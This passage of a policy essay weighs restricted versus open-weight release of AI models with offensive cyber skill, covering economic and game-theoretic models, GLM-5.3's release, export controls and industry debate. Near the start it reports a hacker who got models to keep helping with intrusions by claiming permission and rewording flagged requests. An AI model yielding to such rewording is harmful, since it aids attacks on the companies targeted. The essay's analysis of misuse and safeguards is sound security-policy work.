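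Uren's main example was a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. OALABS Research studied the hacker's working files and found that he often gave only vague instructions, while Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits and collected data. He told the models that he had permission, and in more than 1,000 sessions GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he got the model to comply by rewording the request. Uren believed that by then the hacker could have done equally well with Qwen 3.6 on his own machine.

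This is good evidence that ordinary hacking no longer requires a leading model. It is weaker evidence about Mythos, because both models in the example came out in late 2025. Uren accepted that attackers could not yet ask an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign. His claim about Qwen 3.6 is plausible, but nobody in his account tested it.

The example also supports checking users more than giving up on restrictions. Uren observed that nobody can tell authorised testing from crime without knowing what the user intends. Vetting gives providers at least some evidence of intent, whereas the models in his example had only the hacker's word. Filters may also have improved since then. Fasano and colleagues report that simple ways of getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against current Claude models with their safeguards on, though Anthropic was testing its own products.

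Uren is right that restriction won't keep a capability from attackers permanently, but a delay of several months can still help defenders a lot. Fasano and colleagues say Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during their head start, though that figure doesn't measure how many fixes were installed.

How much a delay helps depends on how quickly users install fixes. Suppose a vendor ships a fix one month after getting a restricted model, and an open equivalent arrives four months after the fix. If half of the remaining unpatched machines install the fix every 12 days, about one in 1,000 is still exposed when the open model appears. If hospital equipment takes 180 days to halve the number unpatched, 63 percent is still exposed. Three more months of delay would reduce that to 45 percent. Delay alone would still leave much of the slowly patched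 equipment exposed, which is a good reason to pair restriction with the spending on basic security that Uren wants.

Restriction also keeps the newest capability from attackers even after an older one has spread. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The lead may be larger after a jump in capability. GLM-5.3 wrote a complete exploit in about one of eight attempts on ExploitBench, while OpenAI reported 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra, though answers in its training data may have helped. By September, the dispute over Mythos Preview was fairly close to moot for exploit writing, but restricting Astra still mattered.

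The delay before a restricted capability appears in open-weight models depends on a few companies' willingness to publish their weights. Alibaba has not published the weights of Qwen4-Max, and Moonshot and Tencent have tried to keep offensive cyber skill out of the models they publish. If other developers do the same, the delay could grow again even if Chinese developers' best models keep catching up with American ones.

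The gap also suggests a way to end restrictions under the proposal by Happe and colleagues. A developer could publish a restricted model once people can download another that is equally good at hacking, since attackers would then gain little from having both. Equal scores on ExploitBench alone would not be enough, given how far GLM-5.3 trailed on long attacks. This rule only works if another developer publishes first, and under the proposal no developer with a strongly offensive model should. Z.ai appears to have been the first to publish a model that writes exploits at the level of Mythos Preview.

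## Weighing the release options with a formal model

Restricting a model with strong offensive cyber capability delays defenders as well as attackers, and the restriction is worth more the longer it delays attackers. Commey's economic model expresses this comparison in formulas and scores each release policy by its effect on society as a whole. The policy that scores best may not be the most profitable for the developer. Most of the inputs are guesses, so the scores are no guide to how to release a particular model, but the formulas still help identify which facts an argument for delay depends on.

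### Policies, groups and symbols

Commey compares four policies:

- controlled access, in which the developer keeps the weights and decides who can use the model
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model immediately and the developer publishes the weights later
- safeguarded open weights, which the developer publishes immediately with refusals and other default safeguards
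- minimally restricted open weights, which the developer publishes immediately with few safeguards or none.

For strongly offensive models, the proposal by Happe and colleagues amounts to controlled access with no end date.

Three groups use the resulting capability. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the developer restricts the model. They might steal the weights, distil the hosted version, buy access through an intermediary or download a rival's model. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get, so publication increases their number. Defenders are the many maintainers, companies and public bodies that protect software. A few of them get early access under a defender-first window.

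| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| λ (lambda) | How fast a group finds an adequate substitute under restriction; the average wait is 1/λ years | 0.95 for skilled attackers (about 13 months), 0.70 for defenders (about 17 months) |
| q | How much the model adds to a group's capability | 1.10 for skilled attackers, 0.95 for defenders |
| ρ (rho) | Discount rate, or how quickly future years lose weight in the calculation | 0.35 a year |
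| τ (tau) | Length of the defender-first window | Up to two years, chosen to give the best score |
| μ (mu) | How fast selected defenders turn access into working protection; the average time is 1/μ years | 2.5 (about 5 months) |
| n | How widely the capability reaches defenders | 0.18 under control, 0.48 in a window, 1 with open weights |
| η (eta) | How much extra protection wider reach produces | 0.55 |
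| b | Yearly benefits such as privacy, competition and local control | 0.08 under control, 0.17 in a window, 0.34 with safeguarded weights, 0.40 with minimally restricted weights |
| m | Yearly harm from opportunistic attackers | 0.62 with minimally restricted weights |
| δ (delta) | Share of that harm that default safeguards prevent | 0.62 |
| f | Share of defenders' capability lost because of default safeguards | 0.13 |
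| I | One-off cost of being unable to recall the weights | 0.38 with safeguards, 0.52 without |

For each year, the model takes a policy's benefits b and subtracts m and the harm from the gap between skilled attackers' and defenders' capability. A large gap does disproportionately more harm than a small one. The policy's score is the sum of these yearly values, with later years given less weight, minus I.

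### Who waits longer under restriction

Commey assumes that a group without a substitute has the same chance of finding one next month however long it has already waited. If λ is the group's yearly rate of finding a substitute, the probability that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. For example, a spy agency that would find one through theft at a rate of 0.5 a year and through foreign releases at 0.45 a year has a combined rate of 0.95.

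A group that gets a substitute at time T has access from then on. After discounting, that access is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ years. Averaging over all possible values of T gives:

discounted access time = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

With the baseline values, skilled attackers have access for about 2.09 years under restriction and defenders for about 1.90. Under the formula, skilled attackers have more access time than defenders if and only if they find substitutes faster, meaning that their λ is higher.

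This doesn't settle whether to restrict the model. Anyone with access from the first day would have 1/0.35, or about 2.86, discounted years of access, so restriction still takes 0.77 years away from skilled attackers and 0.95 from defenders. If attackers could do great damage with those 0.77 years, restriction might be worth the larger loss to defenders. It also keeps the model from opportunistic attackers, who are unlikely to find a substitute on their own.

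### What publication adds for each group

Publication helps a group only if it would otherwise still be without a substitute. At time t, the expected addition to a group's capability is therefore:

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

After one year at the baseline, this is 0.43 for skilled attackers and 0.47 for defenders. An opportunistic attacker, whose λ is close to zero, gains almost the full q.

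Publication can also add more for attackers than for defenders. Commey gives an example in which defenders find substitutes quickly (λ = 1.5) and skilled attackers find them slowly (λ = 0.2). If the model is equally useful to both, publication adds 0.82 for attackers after one year and 0.22 for defenders. In another example, attackers find substitutes faster than defenders (λ = 2 against 0.5), but the model is five times as useful to them as to defenders. Publication then adds 0.68 for attackers and 0.61 for defenders. Anyone who argues that attackers "will get it anyway" therefore has to estimate how soon they would get it and how much they could do with it.

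If the model is simplified so that harm rises linearly with capability, it gives a tipping point above which publication is better than restriction. Even under restriction, skilled attackers would have a substitute during a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the discounted future, or 73 percent at the baseline. Let θ (theta) be the net yearly harm from publication if those attackers could never find a substitute, divided by the yearly harm they do with the capability. Publication is better when λ/(λ + ρ) exceeds θ, or equivalently when λ exceeds ρθ/(1 − θ).

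If θ is 0.7, the tipping point is a λ of about 0.82, so publication is better when skilled attackers would find a substitute in less than about 15 months on average. If θ is 1 or more, which can happen when opportunistic misuse is severe, controlled access is better however quickly they would find one. If θ is zero or less, publication is always better.

Commey also considers a state agency that already has an equally good model, so restriction no longer affects it. Suppose publication would add 0.30 a year in protection and other benefits, cause 0.10 a year in harm from opportunistic misuse and cause a one-off loss of 0.50. At a discount rate of 0.35, that one-off loss is equivalent to 0.175 a year. Publication is still better, but only by 0.025 a year, so slightly more opportunistic misuse would reverse the result.

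### Whether a head start comes in time

Under a defender-first window, selected defenders have to put their protection in place before skilled attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If both waits have constant rates, the probability that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute is μ/(μ + λ). The probability that at least one of these events happens within the window is 1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ). The two probabilities are independent, so Commey can multiply them:

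chance of a head start = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers need three months (λ = 4) and the window lasts one year. The defenders' chance of a head start is 0.111 × 0.989, or about 0.11. An unlimited window would raise it only to one in nine, because attackers usually finish first.

The next table applies the same formula for illustration. It uses the baseline μ of 2.5 in every column except the last, where μ is 5.

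| Attackers' average wait for a substitute | Six-month window | One-year window | Six-month window, defenders twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (λ = 3) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 7 months (λ = 1.71) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Doubling the speed of deployment helps much more than doubling the length of the window. A developer with a limited budget might therefore do better to pay engineers to test and install fixes than to delay publication by another six months.

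The waits of 4 and 7 months come from AISI's estimate of the open-closed gap, which compares the release dates of models with similar test scores. That gap does not measure λ, which describes how soon a particular group can use a substitute it got by any route. A spy agency might steal the weights before any open-weight model catches up, while a small gang might need months after publication to find the hardware.

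The baseline value of μ may also be too high. Anthropic (2026) reported that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, about 12 percent. If maintainers had known about these flaws for three months on average, μ would be about 0.53. A six-month window's chance of success would then be 0.12 or 0.16 in the two cases above.

The three months are an assumption, and maintainers may have patched more flaws than Anthropic knew about. Selected partners with large security teams, such as Mozilla, can also work faster than volunteers. On the other hand, these figures count patches that maintainers have written, which users still have to install.

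The US government is trying to speed up this work. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to government and infrastructure defenders. As Commey notes, the announcement gave no repair times, so Gold Eagle's effect on μ is unknown.

### Which policy scores best

At the baseline, the best defender-first window lasts 1.72 years.

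| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Defender-first window of 1.72 years | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 |
| Controlled access | −1.459 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 |

The scores are in arbitrary units, so only the differences between them matter, and the first two policies nearly tie. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, since it is close to the two-year limit set for the calculation.

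The baseline also assumes that skilled attackers need more than a year to find a substitute. If they need 4 or 7 months on average and nothing else changes, a six-month window scores −1.17 or −1.13 respectively under the published formulas, and longer windows score lower. Controlled access falls to −1.74 or −1.62. Safeguarded open weights stay at −1.11 and now rank first, because restriction delays attackers less but still denies everyone else the benefits of publication.

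However, that result depends on the assumption that default safeguards prevent 62 percent of opportunistic misuse. If they prevent only 30 percent, the score for safeguarded open weights drops to −1.68. A two-year window then scores highest, at −1.52 if attackers need 4 months and −1.44 if they need 7. For hacking, 30 percent seems at least as plausible as 62, since people can easily download models without refusals.

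To see how much the ranking depends on the inputs, Commey repeated the calculation for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, spread evenly over chosen ranges. Safeguarded open weights scored best in 43.6 percent of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted open weights in 6.8 percent.

These shares would be the probabilities that each policy is right only if every combination were equally likely, and there is no evidence for that. The analyst chose the ranges rather than measuring them, and the choice affects the shares. Controlled access wins in 2.5 percent of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and in 38.2 percent in the highest quarter. Extending that range upwards would therefore raise the share for controlled access without any new evidence about attackers.

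Commey tested this by narrowing and widening the ranges. Controlled access ranked first in 7.7 percent of combinations with the narrow ranges and 32.3 percent with the wide ones. Safeguarded open weights still ranked first most often, but with the wide ranges their share was only 33.4 percent. The share for minimally restricted open weights rose from 0.5 percent to 10.6 percent.

Some inputs matter more than one would expect from the argument over delay. The share for controlled access falls from 25.3 percent in the slowest quarter of the range for attackers' substitution to 12.9 percent in the fastest. It falls further, from 31.5 percent to 6.5 percent, as the general benefits of wider access increase. Two people who agree about attackers could therefore still prefer different policies because one cares more about privacy or competition.

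### What the assumptions do to the answer

The assumption of constant rates is convenient but unrealistic. If attackers wait four months on average for a substitute, a constant rate gives them a 22 percent chance of finding one in the first month. But a rival's open-weight model arrives on a particular day, and attackers who depend on it have no substitute until then. If the substitute always arrived after exactly four months, the chance of a head start in a six-month window would be 0.57 instead of 0.43. If it always arrived after exactly seven months, the chance would be 0.71 instead of 0.52.

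If defenders also always needed 4.8 months, the baseline average, they would certainly fail in the four-month case and certainly succeed in the seven-month case. Predicting whether a window will work therefore requires knowing how much the waits vary as well as their averages.

The calculation also treats the two groups' waits for a substitute as independent, but one public release can end both waits. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, attackers and defenders could download it on the same day. The formulas for access time and added capability still hold because they consider each group separately. The policy scores, however, depend on when one group has the capability and the other lacks it. At the baseline, under controlled access, skilled attackers are the only group with a substitute during about 16 percent of the discounted future. If both groups got all their substitutes from the same public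 releases, that figure would be close to zero, and controlled access would score better.

The formulas also assume that a group either has an adequate substitute or has none, but a real model can be a good substitute for one task and a poor one for another. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly above Claude Fable 5's 83.8. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, it scored 54.4 against Fable 5's 78.0. A careful user of the formulas would therefore estimate a separate λ for each skill.

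Commey describes the baseline values as illustrative and lists six quantities that nobody has measured. They include the time skilled attackers need to find a substitute, the harm done by people who could attack only after publication, and how often providers block legitimate defensive work. The model also leaves out leaks from selected defenders, which are one of the main risks of vetted access. Including them would lower the value of a window.

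### Release timing as a race

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the same decision in more detail, representing the separate steps in attacking and repairing software. It uses a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a decision and the others then respond. The developer moves first by choosing how long only defenders have access to a new AI model. A defender and an attacker then compete over up to three flaws for 48 one-week rounds.

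The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. About 11 percent of machines then install the patch each week, so full coverage takes about nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Once the defender has shipped the patch, the attacker can work backwards from it instead. In each round, a player attempts one step. Shipping always succeeds, and every other step succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model the player is using.

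For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues use weekly probabilities of 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. A step with probability p takes 1/p weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, and ignoring the route through the patch, gives these average times:

| Models in use | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
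|---|---|---|
| Both use Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both use Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Attacker uses Opus 4.6, defender uses Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

The gap between the attacker's and defender's models matters far more than how good the models are. If only the defender gets the better model, the defender finishes first on average. If both sides get it, the attacker's lead doubles from about one and a half weeks to three. In the full game, Landolt and colleagues find that moving both players from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender's overall result almost unchanged.

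When the game has two flaws, the developer's best choice for Mythos Preview is a window of 24 rounds, or about 168 days, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate publication to 0.27. With one flaw, the best window is half as long, at 12 rounds. This sensitivity to the number of flaws makes it hard to treat either figure as advice about software with thousands of them. The best length also depends on the penalty the model assigns to delay, which the researchers could not measure and had to choose.

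The evidence for the probabilities is also weak. Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to play five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and to estimate the probabilities from benchmark results. They then varied the estimates according to how much the five disagreed. Some period of early access for defenders was best in 80 to 95 percent of these trials, depending on which new model the developer was releasing. Like Commey's shares, these percentages are not real-world probabilities. The same model also played all five experts, so they may agree because they share its mistakes.

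The two approaches differ most in how they treat substitutes. In the game, the attacker has only the older model until the developer publishes the new one, whereas in Commey's formulas a substitute can arrive at any time. If attackers take 4 months on average to find one, the probability that they still have none after 168 days is only 0.25, and if they take 7 months it is 0.45. A 168-day window for Mythos Preview would still have had a few weeks left when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. By then, defenders had probably lost much of their advantage, at least in exploit writing.

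The game is also limited as a guide to Anthropic's actual decision because it has no option for a public hosted version with strong filters, which is how Anthropic released Fable 5. It covers early access for defenders, immediate publication and complete withholding, and Landolt and colleagues leave safeguards such as filters to future work. Vetted access without an end date corresponds to a window that lasts all 48 rounds, which does worse than a 24-round window because the assumed penalty for delay keeps growing.

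Developers may also choose a policy that is not best for society. Landolt and colleagues note that a developer worried about lost sales may end the window too soon. Commey points out that a company earning money from hosted access may restrict a model for longer than security requires, while one that gains from wide adoption may publish too early because other people suffer the harm from misuse.

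### Two weeks' notice before GLM-5.3

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is a real case of a developer warning affected organisations before publishing the weights. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that people could already use the model through Z.ai's coding products and API during the two weeks between the announcement and the publication of the weights. Axios describes a tiered programme that gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. If both accounts are right, the partners had special access but were not the only people who could use the model.

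Z.ai had tested its models on real software with outside teams. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Together they reported 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes Z.ai's public register of these findings, which lists 1,364 (56 percent) as submitted by the company Clouditera Security and 325 by a laboratory at Tsinghua.

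These teams helped find the flaws, while the warnings were for the maintainers of the affected software. My Big Plunge reports that Z.ai was notifying the affected projects, and Axios says some of the flaws were in the Linux kernel and in VMware and Apache projects. Ding and Anderson mention the warnings but give no names or dates.

It is therefore unclear how much notice each maintainer received. Some may have heard privately well before the public announcement, and others may have had only a few days.

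According to noze, Z.ai had publicly disclosed 53 of the 2,436 findings by 18 August, and the other 2,383 were still under embargo. Some of the embargoed findings may already have had patches. But if many still had none at the end of August, Z.ai gave attackers a tool that could find the same flaws.

Two weeks is very short in both models. With Commey's baseline value of μ, a representative defender has about a 9 percent chance of finishing within two weeks, even if no attacker finds a substitute in that time. For that chance to reach 50 percent, defenders would need to finish in about 20 days on average. In the game by Landolt and colleagues, a defender who starts with a confirmed flaw needs at least three weekly rounds to write, test and ship a patch, so the weights would be public before the patch shipped.

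The comparison is slightly unfair to Z.ai because simple repairs can take much less than a week per step. The warnings also saved maintainers, even those without access to the model, the work of finding the flaws. Z.ai separately offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, as Axios reports, and that service can continue after publication.

The software industry's usual disclosure deadline for a single flaw is 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension. Commey would tie a defender-first window to results, such as tested patches and the number of protected systems, instead of fixing its length in advance. Z.ai, for example, could have waited to release GLM-5.3 until maintainers had repaired, say, 80 percent of the most serious findings. A few slow projects could then have delayed the release indefinitely, so the rule would also need a final date.

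## Which rules bind developers, and who argues for what

Z.ai itself chose to wait two weeks between announcing GLM-5.3 and publishing its weights. A government that wanted to give maintainers more time would have had to bind the company before the weights came out, because there would have been little it could order afterwards.

### What the law can still reach after publication

Governments can put duties on the developer, on the companies that distribute or run the model, and on the person who misuses it.

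| Who has to obey | What the law can demand | What it can't reach once copies exist |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Tests, a licence, a delay, or no publication at all | Copies that other people hold; a fine recalls nothing |
| Sites that distribute weights | Removal of a model | Private copies and sites in other countries |
| Companies that host models or rent out chips | Identity checks, logs, filters on hosted models | Foreign hosts and the attacker's own hardware |
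| The person who misuses the model | Criminal penalties | People whom the police can't identify, or whose government protects them |

Rules for developers have the best chance of working, because few companies develop these models and the weights are still in one place. But these rules require someone to judge the danger before attackers have tried the model and before anyone has written the scaffolds that will make it more capable.

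Rules for hosts are more effective for large models than for small ones. Kimi K3 needs roughly two eight-chip servers, so most people who want their own copy will have to rent them, and requiring rental firms to check customers would cover many of those people. This requirement would miss anyone running Qwen3.8-27B on a home computer. If small models keep improving, such rules will cover less and less of the danger.

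The same criminal law applies whichever model an attacker uses, but the evidence is held in different places. The police can ask Anthropic for the logs of a suspicious account, but if the attacker ran a private copy of an open-weight model, most of the evidence is on the attacker's own machine. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence and security institute RUSI, therefore urges the UK to clarify how its investigatory powers (the legal powers to obtain data and search devices) apply to open-weight models before criminals use them routinely. It notes that most documented misuse has so far involved closed models. Settling the question early seems sensible and takes little effort, though it won't help much against a spy group in a country that refuses to cooperate.

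### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Governments have tried to restrict hacking tools through export controls before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among several dozen states to coordinate their export controls on weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member writes the controls into its own law. In 2013 the members added intrusion software to the list of controlled items.

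Defenders send each other the same things that attackers do, so a broad control could restrict them too. If a researcher in Vienna found a flaw in an American company's router and wrote an exploit to prove it, emailing the exploit to the company could require an export licence. Happe and colleagues report that critics objected to this effect on cross-border sharing of vulnerabilities and on international bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Researchers, bounty platforms and large vendors protested between 2015 and 2017. The United States declined to implement the text as originally written, and the members narrowed it to leave room for benign security work.

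The drafters defined the controlled item by its technique, which attackers and defenders share, and so imposed paperwork on thousands of researchers. The episode supports a lesson about that definition, not the broader conclusion that export controls on hacking capability can't work. A rule about "AI that finds vulnerabilities" would repeat that mistake almost exactly. A rule about the weights of a few very capable models would apply to a handful of companies with legal departments, though it would still hurt defenders who depend on those weights.

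### China's draft export list

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, which would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of exports that China bans or licenses. The catalogue has mostly covered manufacturing. The previous revision added methods for making lithium-ion batteries, according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

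Of the 40 additions, 23 concern AI. The draft would ban six of these and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. In its published answers to questions, China's commerce ministry lists AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code among the technologies that would be banned, and AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities among those that would need a licence.

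The draft thus distinguishes attacking from finding flaws, but the evidence on Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests the two are hard to separate inside a model. According to the law firm, the banned entries on cyberattack and malicious code refer to highly sensitive systems, such as critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government networks. It advises companies to judge a technology by what it does and was designed for, not by the product's name. It is unclear whether the ban covers a general coding model that also writes good exploits.

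Another entry covers the core technology of large models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model needs to meet only one of three conditions:

- training that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten on some measure, such as performance, usage or safety.

The law firm also reads the conditions as alternatives. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) instead ties the size and ranking conditions to training on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could harm national security or public safety if leaked.

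None of the three conditions measures hacking ability directly. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold by 20 October, and that only four Chinese models released since mid-2024 had more than two trillion parameters. Kimi K3 was one of the four, and none was from Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which CAISI considered the most capable open-weight model for hacking, would therefore come under this entry only if it ranked in the top ten.

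The treatment of a licensed model would depend on how it leaves China:

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign users call the model through an API, app or website | Outside the control on large models |
| A foreign customer receives the weights | Licence needed |
| The developer runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Counts as an export, but can qualify for automatic licensing |
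| The developer publishes the weights | Automatic licensing or a similar easing |
| The weights are already public | Outside the control |

The ministry says that automatic licensing would let most such exports proceed as soon as the company reports them, which is a light burden for a rule that newspapers have described as a curb on Chinese AI. An automatic licence presumably wouldn't allow the export of a banned technology, so the effect on models with strong offensive cyber capability depends on how officials interpret the ban. The rules for hosted models leave another gap, because a foreign attacker could still pay to use a Chinese model through its API.

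ChinaTalk points out that the exclusion for published weights also gives companies an incentive to release very large models before the rules become final, which would be an odd result for a security measure. Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba have nonetheless been more cautious with their recent releases.

The two ministries accepted comments until 15 November, and Ding and Anderson still described the text as a draft two days later. One part was already in force, and since 16 October companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, including exports already under way on that date. Registration creates a record but does not give the ministry an automatic veto. ChinaTalk notes that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover publishing weights.

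Security may not be the only motive for China's controls on large models, which ChinaTalk sees mainly as protection for Chinese intellectual property. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards these cyber capabilities as strategic assets. If he is right, China could tighten the rules because a model is valuable to the state, even if publishing it would add little danger.

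### The EU's duties for open models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, regulates developers who put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. Article 53 excuses developers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, provided the developers publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

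The relief does not cover models with systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of China's figure, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The Act's recitals list offensive cyber capabilities among the risks to consider. Under Article 55, developers of such models, open or closed, must conduct tests, including adversarial ones, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or tampering.

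The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk. Those models would be above the European threshold and well below the Chinese one.

These articles do not forbid publishing a model's weights, but a developer that has published them has few ways left to mitigate a risk. Article 93 allows the Commission to order a model's withdrawal or recall, but such an order is effective only if the model is hosted.

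Regulators could enforce the Act most easily before a model is published, by treating a plan to publish one with strong offensive cyber capability as a failure to mitigate risk. The text leaves open whether they would interpret the Act that way. They would also need leverage over a company that has no office or customers in Europe but whose model Europeans can still download.

### American action on closed models and Chinese open ones

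In 2026 Washington moved faster against American closed models than against Chinese open ones. The June restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 targeted foreign nationals. Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press story, says that the Commerce Department "asked" Anthropic to bar them. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) says that Washington barred them. The legal difference is that a company can refuse a request, but either way access stopped until the government lifted the restriction. Washington could do this because the weights were closed and a single company controlled access.

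The publicly known US measures against Chinese open-weight models are mostly plans. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered measures including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models. Reports in July also said that some officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In October, The Straits Times still called US sanctions "potential".

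A ban on business use would do little to stop hackers, because criminals would ignore it. Meanwhile, an American company in Hugging Face's position would lose the model it needed to investigate an attack. The ban might make more sense if the aim were to protect against backdoors in the models or to put pressure on Chinese developers.

### The industry letter

A group of companies responded to the July reports on 24 July with an open letter to American policymakers, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land (2026) counted 77 signatories at the start, and the later list has more than 200, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Hugging Face also signed, as did Mozilla, which had benefited greatly from restricted access to Mythos, and CrowdStrike, which later documented attacks run on DeepSeek.

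Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights encourage competition, keep customers from being locked into one provider, and let organisations build on advanced models without training their own. They want the government to pay for shared datasets and tools and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as an ordinary technique, while accepting that companies may take action against unlawful copying of closed models.

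On security, the signatories concede that nobody can recall published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. Their best argument is that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable strength. Hugging Face had described such a need eight days earlier. The signatories add that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure, and that outsiders may not be able to tell when a closed model goes wrong. The June restriction lends some support to the concern about single points of failure, because one decision in Washington cut off users in many countries.

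The claim about comparable strength doesn't show that developers should supply it by publishing weights, since vetted access can also supply it if approval comes in time. The letter would be more persuasive if it dealt with the models for which this choice is hardest, but it names no level of offensive skill at which a developer should withhold the weights.

Its comparison with open-source software is also incomplete. Fixing a flaw in an open-source program protects everyone who updates, but releasing a safer open-weight model doesn't stop attackers from using the older version. Researchers also learn much less from reading weights than from reading source code.

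The signatories also ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This standard is reasonable for a product that its maker can withdraw, but published weights cannot be withdrawn once harm has been demonstrated. On the other hand, a rule that required developers to disprove every harm a government could imagine would stop all publication. Testing before release is an obvious compromise, and Anthropic's reply takes roughly this position.

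### Amodei's reply

Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post published by Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also rejected the ban on business use, arguing that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

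His main worry is that an authoritarian government could build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argues that this danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. His second worry is misuse of powerful models. He thinks open weights may carry more of that risk because they are hard to safeguard or monitor and impossible to recall.

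He proposes tighter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Smaller models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Only the tests bear directly on the release decision. Their great advantage is that each model would be judged on its test results, so nobody would have to settle the general argument about openness first.

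But the post doesn't say what should happen when a model fails. If testers find that a model writes reliable exploits, a closed developer can add filters, vet its users and try again. An open developer can remove some of the skill, with results like Moonshot's, or withhold the weights. A test with the same pass mark for both could therefore amount to an undeclared ban on publishing the weights of the strongest models. This may be the right outcome for strongly offensive models, and it is close to what Happe and colleagues propose, but its supporters should argue for it openly and state the threshold.

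Amodei also disputes the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In his example from biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while the defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with the American vaccine programme Operation Warp Speed.

This is a strong argument about biology, but much of it doesn't carry over to hacking. A software patch costs almost nothing to copy, and developers can search their code for flaws before release, which has no equivalent for the human body. But patches, like vaccines, take time to reach everyone. Hospital equipment that waits months for a patch is a little like an unvaccinated population, though the harm is usually smaller and doesn't spread from person to person.

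The letter has the reverse weakness, because its case for giving defenders comparable models is about cybersecurity, where finding a flaw is the first step in both exploiting and repairing it. Someone defending against a virus gains much less from a model that can design one. Each side could be right about its own example, and a sensible policy might be stricter about biological skill than about hacking.

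Amodei presents the balance of attack and defence as a question for tests before release. Tests can measure a model's capabilities, but not how quickly factories will install patches or whether more defenders than attackers will use the model. Someone has to collect that information separately.

### The charge of protectionism

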